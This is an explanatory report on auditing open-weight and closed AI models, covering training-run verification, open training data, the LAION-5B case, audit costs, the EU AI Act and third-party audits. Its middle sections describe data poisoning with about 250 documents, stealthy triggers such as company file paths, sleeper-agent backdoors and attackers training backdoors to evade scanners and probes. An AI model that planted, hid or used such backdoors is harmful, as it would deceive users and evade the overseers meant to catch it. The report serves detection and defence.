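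Going by the speed Gensyn measured on a single machine, repeating a typical step would take one H100 about 15 minutes, and a home computer longer. That is manageable for one step, but checking them all would take about as much computing as the original training. Checking a sample is cheaper and can miss a small deception. If a developer tampered with k steps and auditors check a random fraction f of all the steps, then

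P(caught) ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 10 training steps were tampered with, auditors who check 1% of the run have about a 10% chance of catching at least one. They would have to check about 26% of the run to raise that chance to 95%.

Donaghy and colleagues describe this scheme but report no results from outside auditors. Their evidence comes from their own run, which they restarted several times after engineering problems. Each restart repeated some steps, so they could compare the new fingerprints with the old ones. They call RepOps "proprietary". If auditors can't read its source code, they have to trust Gensyn for part of the check.

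Standard software trained the same design about five times as fast as Gensyn's method on the same GPUs, or nearly seven times as fast if the time for Gensyn's fingerprinting is included. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much text as the Allen Institute for AI used for OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

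Much of that overhead comes from supporting many kinds of chip. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues required exact repeatability only on one machine with eight H100s, training a model with 7 billion weights took 1.6–8.2% longer. This approach would suit auditors who can rent the same hardware as the developer. However, the researchers warn that one common way of splitting a very large model across GPUs is much harder to make repeatable, and that existing fixes reduce the speed at which the GPUs exchange data by 64–89%.

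OPEN-1B shows that outsiders could check a small model's training exactly, so the obstacle Zingg and colleagues describe is cost and engineering. OPEN-1B covers only the first stage of training, on general text, and not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. A perfect match would show only that the published data produced the weights. An auditor would then know exactly which documents went in, but would still have to work out what the model learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far in writing that she could be certain which biases may be present.

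### What people can do with open data anyway

Open training data is useful even when nobody can prove that it is complete. For example, it can help outsiders check test scores. Developers advertise their models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and a model trained on those questions may have memorized the answers. Anyone can search open data for the questions, and finding them is a good reason to distrust the score. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the score is sound, because a dishonest developer could have trained on the questions and left them out of the release.

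People can also look for the source of something a model wrote. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, note that a model's weights contain no links back to its training data by default. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, instead searches the training data for long passages that match the model's answer word for word, and shows the user the documents they came from. If a model states a false date, for instance, the user may find a web page with the same mistake.

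A long, unusual match suggests that the model trained on the published text, but it does not rule out other training data. A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same words elsewhere. The tool also misses anything the model has paraphrased.

Some training data also consists of answers written by other models, including much of the material Nvidia used to teach Nemotron 3 maths and coding. Zingg and colleagues warn that a model trained on another's output can inherit that model's traits. Someone tracing an odd habit through such data may find that it came from a model whose own training data is secret.

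### The LAION-5B case

These searches work best on problems that the developer did not know about and had no reason to hide. The best-known example involves LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights anyone could download.

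In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B dataset included links to child sexual abuse images. He compared images linked in the dataset with fingerprints of known abuse material, and child-protection organisations helped confirm more than 1,000 matches. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed.

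In this case, the audit worked for the dataset. An outsider inspected it, found something seriously wrong and told the public, and the publisher fixed it. He could not have done this with a secret dataset, and a company that found the same thing in its own data might never have said so. But by then the list had been public for more than a year and a half, available to anyone who wanted the illegal images.

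Removing links from the list did not change models that developers had already trained on the images, and people went on using and sharing copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5. To benefit from the cleaned data, a developer had to train a new model on it, and users had to switch to that model.

### Why developers withhold data

Open data is easy to search, which also creates legal risk. Data taken from the web usually includes copyrighted work and personal details. If a developer publishes it, writers can search for their own books, and Zingg and colleagues say that a match is indisputable proof of use. The law is still unsettled, and they report that this uncertainty has already led developers to publish less data. Keeping the data private does not fully protect a developer. Anthropic does so, but authors sued it, and a court gave final approval to a settlement in July 2026.

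Developers can reduce the risk by removing personal details from the data before training, or by training in a way that makes the model less likely to repeat text word for word. Neither method is fully reliable, and outsiders who read the code for these methods still can't confirm that the developer used it to make the released model.

Data can also become unavailable after release. RedPajama's developers withdrew the books from their large open dataset after reports of copyright infringement. In February 2025 a Finnish news archive ended the licence for using its full texts. Anyone who wants to repeat training that used such material must have kept a copy, and may no longer have the right to use it.

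Private data can make a model better, but its owners rarely agree to publication, so some developers now release most of their training data and withhold the rest. Outsiders can still search most of the data, but they cannot run an exact check like OPEN-1B's, because repeating a training step requires every document used in it.

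## Detecting behaviour hidden in a model on purpose

Someone who plants a fault in a model will probably also hide it, which makes planted faults the hardest case for an auditor. The usual method is data poisoning, which means adding material to the training data to teach the model a behaviour the attacker wants. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass all of them.

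Zingg and colleagues describe several possible attackers. An outsider can post poisoned text on websites that developers often copy, which threatens closed models as well as open ones. An employee can tamper with the data, the code or the weights, and the developer itself can be dishonest. Anyone can also download an open model, add a backdoor and publish the result as a derivative. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that open models are often modified and republished many times, which makes it easier for one person to slip in a backdoor.

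### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. This implied that an attacker would need far more of it to affect larger models, which train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

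A hundred documents were too few. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest models' data was

(250 × 1,680) / 260 billion = 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest models, the same documents made up about 0.0035% of the data.

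The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened it.

The researchers also tested a more harmful behaviour, but only by poisoning fine-tuning data, which is usually harder for an outsider to reach than the web. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when Llama's clean data was increased a hundredfold. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a finished assistant dangerous. Anthropic says it is unclear whether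 the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as bypassing safeguards, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors in agents that run commands on a computer. One of its triggers is a file path that includes a company's name. The company's own machines would supply this trigger, so the attacker would not need to feed the agent a strange phrase, and a security filter would have little reason to block the path.

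Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison before defenders examine the data and the model. That advantage depends on who can examine them. Only the developer and its invited auditors can examine a closed model and its data. When a model's weights are open but its training data is secret, outsiders can examine the model but not the data.

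### What the undetectability theorem covers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors. One of their two main results is about auditors with black-box access, who can only query the model. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. An input with a valid signature gets the attacker's answer and any other input gets the normal one, so the auditor would have to forge a signature to see any difference. This works for any model, as long as nobody can forge the signatures, but an auditor who can read the model's internals may notice the check.

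The other result holds even when an auditor has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It covers a narrow kind of training called random-feature learning, in which the developer fills one part of the model with random numbers, leaves them fixed and trains only what comes after. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that look just as random but contain a secret pattern. To find the pattern, an auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

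Goldwasser and colleagues therefore concluded that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can detect every backdoor in a classifier. An attacker who uses a construction other than theirs may still leave traces. Developers also normally train every layer of a language model, so the white-box result does not directly cover the models in this debate.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains why ordinary poisoning can't achieve the same secrecy. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The poisoned data consists of inputs labelled according to that rule. If training on this data produces a model that follows the rule, then the training is itself a way of learning the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule about equally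 well:

P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

V is the attacker's rule, h is the defender's reconstruction, and x is a new input. ε₁ is the fraction of triggers that fail to set off the backdoor, and ε₀ is the fraction of ordinary inputs that set it off by mistake. Both fractions are small in a reliable backdoor, and this makes the defender's reconstruction accurate. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

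Kaneko's experiments on four language models are consistent with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

However, the defender in this proof already has examples of triggered inputs, while a real auditor may have none until something goes wrong. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing the rule is a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof covers only attackers who insert a backdoor through the labels on poisoned data. It therefore offers the least protection against a dishonest developer, who has the most control over the model and can write a backdoor directly into the weights or rig the random numbers used in training.

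### Scanning the weights for a trigger

Microsoft has built a scanner for open-weight models that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the behaviour. The researchers can get a model to repeat those examples.

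The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it write what comes next. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then searches the output for recurring strings, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

Next, the scanner puts pieces of these strings in front of a few simple questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its choice of words becomes more predictable, and its answers move away from what it would normally write. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one often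 sets off the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger, and it detected 36 of them. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code. The test setup came from a 2024 Anthropic study of such "sleeper agents", in which standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. That would be far too high for someone scanning thousands of models on a sharing website. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. The scanner's last step used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a user still has to decide which kinds of bad behaviour to measure.

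Bullwinkel and colleagues do not guarantee that the scanner will find a backdoor. They designed it mainly for fixed triggers, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial triggers useless for detection. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and that it needs the model's files. Outsiders therefore can't use it on a closed model that they reach only through an interface, but the company that owns the model could.

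Other detectors compare a suspect model with clean ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks at how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and flags every backdoor in its tests. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with an unusually low learning rate (the setting for how far each training step moves the weights). After the researchers adjusted for the size of the changes, it still flagged all 50 models with backdoors in that run, but none of the six clean ones. This approach suits derivative models because an auditor can usually get the original model and make clean versions to compare.

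### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

A trigger can also be a topic, a tone or a situation, in which case there may be no special string for a scanner to recover. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

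Their most successful method, also the simplest, was to add about 24,000 candidate words or word fragments, one at a time, to some 150 prompts and count how often each candidate produced the feared behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Gradient searches never found the trigger, and instead found gibberish that broke the model's safeguards in general.

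In testing the simple method, the researchers had two advantages that a real auditor would lack. They had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, and they tried each candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The method needs only the model's outputs, so in principle it would work on a closed model, but that would take about 3.6 million queries per model. Having the weights makes this kind of brute-force search practical.

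The attack that Hughes and colleagues regard as their stealthiest made a model speak badly of one famous person whenever a conversation turned to that person, without needing a special trigger word. The six models they list did this in 55% to 100% of relevant answers. Searching for odd tokens would not reveal the attack to an auditor who didn't already suspect that person was the target. But anyone who did suspect it could check by asking the model a few questions, with or without access to the weights.

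*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method meant to find such triggers without starting from a suspicion. The auditor takes a public model that is assumed to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs a larger set of prompts through both models and reads the prompts on which the models differ most.

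In one test, the hidden behaviour was to quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner relies on a model having memorised its poisoned training data, and the researchers found only weak signs of memorisation in this model. With their own method, prompts containing the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to try something close to it, and these near misses scored only 3.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The near-miss figure ranged from 0.5 to 3.7 across the four backdoors the researchers built themselves. The method could therefore give an auditor a useful list of topics to investigate, if the public model is clean and her prompts come close enough to the trigger.

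Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the planted action and wants to find its trigger. They studied triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their tools, which work on a model's internals, recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A backdoor may be easier to catch as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to build the probes. Someone who runs their own copy of a model could keep a probe on during use. However, according to the same paper, the result comes from controlled models, and an attacker who knows about a probe could train the backdoor to evade it.

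### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Researchers planted all these backdoors themselves. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a hidden pattern in a model that people were already using. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1. It then repeated them with irrelevant details about the customer, such as line of business or location, for a total of 121 versions of each task.

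When the prompt had no added details, 19% of the model's code had security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

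The Tibet figure may partly reflect chance and grading errors. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each version of the prompt, so 27.2% means 68 insecure programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 versions, one or two gaps this large could easily appear by chance. Another language model graded the code, and it was 91% accurate on a sample that a person had also graded. The evidence is stronger for a general pattern than for any single phrase, because CrowdStrike found significant effects for several politically sensitive references.

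CrowdStrike could find the pattern without inspecting the model's weights because it guessed the right topics. Political sensitivities in China are well known, and anyone can put the words in a prompt and count the flaws in the resulting code. Because the weights were open, CrowdStrike could also rule out other explanations. It ran the model on its own, without the filters that DeepSeek might place around its app, so the change must have come from the model itself.

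This does not show that anyone planted the behaviour. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain it and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model then came to associate these groups with something bad. In similar cases elsewhere, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in unrelated tasks. The size of the effect doesn't show whether it was deliberate. An increase of eight percentage points would be of little use in an attack, but a careful attacker might want an effect small enough to pass for an accident.

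### What weights and data each add

DeepSeek's training data would be better evidence of intent than its weights. If the data included examples that paired mentions of Tibet with insecure code, someone probably put them there deliberately. If it included only political material, CrowdStrike's explanation would look more likely. But DeepSeek published the weights without the data. Zingg and colleagues point out that responsibility would be hard to prove even with the data, since a developer can collect poisoned data that someone else left on the web.

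Open training data is a poor place to start looking for hidden behaviour, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would be looking for perhaps 250 documents among hundreds of millions, and poisoned text need not look strange. The data becomes much more useful once a scan of the weights has produced a suspicious phrase. She can then search for that phrase, read the documents that contain it and perhaps find the website they came from, and the developer can remove those documents before training the next model. Publishing the data also creates a risk, since it can show an outsider which websites are worth poisoning.

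The search fails if the developer left the poisoned documents out of the published data. An exact check of the training run, like the one for OPEN-1B, would rule out both this and later edits to the weights, and would leave the developer much less freedom to rig the random numbers. Any poison would then have to be in the published data, where auditors could at least look for it.

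## How much outside auditing open and closed models receive

Scanning a model's weights or searching its training data helps only if someone does it. Outsiders don't need the developer's permission to scan published weights, but they still need computers, money and a reason to choose that model over others.

### The cost of running a large model

To run a model at a useful speed, an auditor has to fit all its weights into the memory of her GPUs. If each weight takes up one byte, the sum is simple:

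GLM-5.2: 744 billion weights × 1 byte = 744 gigabytes (GB)

Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion weights × 1 byte = 2,800 GB

An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 GB of memory. Nvidia's H200, a GPU made for data centres, has 141 GB, so GLM-5.2 needs at least six of them and Kimi K3 at least twenty. Cloud companies usually rent these chips in machines of eight. GLM-5.2 fits on one machine, with room left for the text it is working on, while Kimi K3 needs three. At an assumed $4 per GPU per hour, renting them costs about $770 a day for GLM-5.2 and $2,300 for Kimi K3. Governments, large companies and well-funded nonprofits can afford either, and many university groups could afford GLM-5.2 for a few days.

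Compression makes a model cheaper to run, but an auditor who tests the compressed version is testing a slightly different model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in one byte, though a two-byte version also exists. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that it used the one-byte version because the developer, Z.ai, seemed to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to make sure that neither compression nor its own set-up had made the model worse.

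White-box tests can cost much more. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights with the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer must also store gradients and running averages. For GLM-5.2 that is roughly 12,000 GB, the memory of 85 H200 GPUs. Auditors need far less memory if they train only a small add-on, but many more people can afford to question a large open model than to retrain it.

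An auditor's cheapest option is to pay a company that already hosts the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that one long simulated cyberattack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI did not buy the open models from their developers, so its own costs may have differed. An auditor who uses a host normally gives up white-box access and has to trust the host to serve the right model.

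### What developers disclose

Outsiders have less to work out when developers publish information about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 things they could disclose, such as where their training data came from, how much computing they used, how they tested the model or how people use it. The average score was 41 out of 100.

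The group averages that Wan and colleagues give imply that the five companies whose flagship model was open scored about 50 on average, compared with about 35 for the eight whose flagship was closed. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole lead. They averaged 81, while the other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models have far more influence, averaged 30. IBM and AI21 Labs also sell mainly to businesses, as does Writer, the only closed developer among the top three. Having business customers may explain the high scores better than openness does.

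Meta's record also suggests that releasing weights does little to make a company disclose other things. Of the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025, and its flagship model was open both times. Its score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, although the indicators changed, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have scored low partly because neither submitted a report. The researchers had to collect the information themselves, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

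The index measures how much companies disclose, not how much outsiders examine. A company can score well without giving an auditor access, and outsiders can test an open model even if its developer discloses little. Most of the companies published test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

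### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, four main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the first two for developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The other two still apply because, according to the Act's preamble, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or about how the developer respected copyright.

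A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption. Its developer must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

A model that uses 40 billion weights for each token would therefore cross the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. Outsiders often cannot do this calculation because they don't know the size of the training data. NVIDIA's documentation for GLM-5.2, for example, lists it as "Undisclosed". The Act relies first on developers to notify the European Commission when a model has crossed the threshold.

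Critics worry that the exemption rewards companies for calling a model open while keeping the most useful information private. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed more than 45 generative AI systems and found that many so-called open-source models were open-weight at best, and that many providers were avoiding scrutiny by withholding information about training. The Act waives documentation of how the developer designed, trained and tested the model, and nobody can recover most of that from the weights.

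The documentation would have gone to regulators and business customers, so the public loses little directly. The largest models are not exempt, so any loss of scrutiny falls on smaller open models, which probably also attract fewer outside testers.

### Testing open models without permission

GLM-5.2 shows how quickly outsiders can test a prominent open model. Z.AI released it on 16 June 2026, and by 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported results from two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to its summary (2026). AISI and the security company Irregular also tested the model. Irregular ran it on its own machines for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*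 describes another evaluation, by the nonprofit SaferAI.

CAISI did not need Z.AI's cooperation to test the model, because it could download the weights from Hugging Face and run them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.AI's interface. It tested the model's hacking ability, its safeguards and whether attackers could hijack it when it worked as an agent. Z.AI had published no results on any of the three. Z.AI had placed the model's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Z.AI and Concordia AI had predicted in their framework that outsiders would find discrepancies of this kind.

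However, CAISI did not use most of what white-box access allows. It only gave the model prompts and tasks and scored the results, and it did not test a version with the trained-in safeguards removed. Having the weights let it test a fixed copy independently of the developer. By NTIA's rule of counting only what open weights add, that is a real benefit, but a narrower one than proponents of the audit argument claim.

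CAISI ran many of the same tests on closed models through interfaces. To measure their full abilities, it used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the filters that the public versions have, so the comparison depended on the companies' cooperation. A university researcher could run the tests on open models but would have trouble getting unfiltered versions of the closed ones.

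Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 allow a rough comparison of testing before and after a model's weights are published. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, whereas they had been able to use several benchmarks for GLM-5.2. Lack of time may also have limited the testing, since they published only a week after launch.

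Developers of open models sometimes also arrange private testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI held back the weights of its next model for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. This testing was less independent than the GLM-5.2 tests because Z.AI chose the partners, but they could find problems while the company could still keep the weights private.

All this attention went to some of the world's most capable open models, and most of it concerned hacking or biology. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone inspects the thousands of less famous models on Hugging Face, or that outsiders check the famous ones as closely for other faults.

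### Auditing closed models by invitation

In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, ran a pilot assessment of the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part, and METR reported the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

The terms of outside audits vary widely, even between the same auditor and company. For its September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

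In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, or unintended aims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

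METR read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that private access is valuable, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgment because they cannot examine the examples.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report and did not investigate Anthropic's systems themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

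Anthropic then gave METR much more access. In October, six METR staff began to receive nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, as Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The company kept the right to redact confidential information, and the following month it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that these details might help its competitors move faster.

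METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, and disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Outsiders are less able to check the findings that came from the deeper access. By contrast, anyone who can rent the machine can repeat CAISI's public benchmarks on GLM-5.2, though not its private ones.

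More companies may soon have auditors. In September 2026, six companies signed a set of White House commitments that included independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The commitments had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

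The commitments apply to companies whether their models are open or closed. Meta and Nvidia publish open models, so an auditor could in principle examine the training of a model whose weights anyone can download. But the Chinese companies that make most of the capable open-weight models have not signed.

Auditors also need specific claims to check and agreed ways to check them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore thinks it is premature to talk of verification. Without agreed rules like those for financial accounts, the six companies' auditors may have to judge evidence that experts interpret differently.

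No published count of audits by type of release appears to exist. Brundage and colleagues say that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, which could mean either closed chatbots or downloaded models. A useful count would also need to separate a morning of prompting from months inside a company, and to allow for how many people use each model. The cases show that outsiders examine both open and closed models, but without such a count we can't tell which kind gets more scrutiny.

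### Reporting what auditors find

An auditor who finds a flaw has to tell someone who can act on it. In ordinary software, she can usually send a report to the company's security team, agree on a publication date and get a public identifier for tracking the flaw. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Transparency Index, argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that the equivalent arrangements for AI are far less developed.

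One of the three changes they recommend is a standard flaw report, with rules of conduct for researchers, so that a developer can reproduce a problem and decide how urgent it is. A report that a chatbot "gave racist advice" is hard to use unless it also gives the version, the prompts and how often the problem occurred. Another is for developers to run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect researchers from legal action. Security programmes may reject a report about biased answers because it doesn't involve a break-in. Testing a model's safeguards can also look like misuse and break the terms of service, so researchers may lose their accounts.

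They also recommend a shared system for sending reports of a flaw to everyone it might affect. The same attack often works on several companies' models. For example, researchers found attacks on an open model that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. A report sent to one developer doesn't help the other developers or the businesses that have built products on their models.

Open weights remove one of these obstacles, because a researcher running her own copy has no account to lose, although the model's licence may still restrict what she does. But open weights also make it harder to warn everyone running the model or its derivatives about a flaw, because the developer usually has no list of them. Publishing the flaw may reach them, but attackers may read about it first.

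## Finding and repairing security flaws in open models

After an auditor reports a flaw, someone has to repair it and users have to install the repair. Supporters of open models expect this to happen because they think it has happened with open-source software. The Linux Foundation, in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), credits shared tools, transparent review and "a broad community of defenders" with making that software more secure, and argues that AI needs the same practices. The foundation hosts many of the best-known open-source projects, so it knows this history well but also has a stake in how people interpret it.

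### The record in open-source software

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the many-reviewers argument its best-known form in the 1990s: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Suppose N people review a program and each would find a particular bug at an average rate of λ times a year. If they work independently, the average wait until someone finds it is

average wait = 1 / (N × λ)

If each reviewer has about a 1% chance per year of finding a flaw, 1,000 reviewers would take about five weeks on average to find it, and ten would take ten years. Only people who examine the relevant code count as reviewers here, and there may be very few of them. When the security expert Marcus Ranum released a free firewall toolkit, more than 2,000 sites used it, but only ten people sent him feedback or fixes.

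Attackers can read open code too. If D is the combined rate at which people who would report the bug find it, and A is the rate for people who would exploit it, then

P(a defender finds it first) = D / (D + A)

If publishing the code makes both attackers and defenders ten times faster at finding flaws, the probability that defenders find a given flaw first stays the same. Openness improves security only if it helps defenders more than attackers or leads to faster repairs.

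Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that open and closed programs do not differ significantly in the number or severity of their vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the records of 17 widely used programs up to early 2009, including Windows, Red Hat Linux, Internet Explorer and Firefox. The typical flaw scored 5.7 out of 10 for severity in the open programs and 6.8 in the closed ones, but with so few programs the difference could be due to chance.

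The median open program had no patch for 17.6% of its published flaws, compared with 30.4% for the median closed program. The closed programs varied widely. Microsoft had left only 4% of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched, but about two thirds of those in its web browser and email program. No open program did nearly that badly. Openness may therefore protect users from the worst neglect, although the maker's policy seems to matter more. Seventeen programs are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either group, and the records cover only published flaws.

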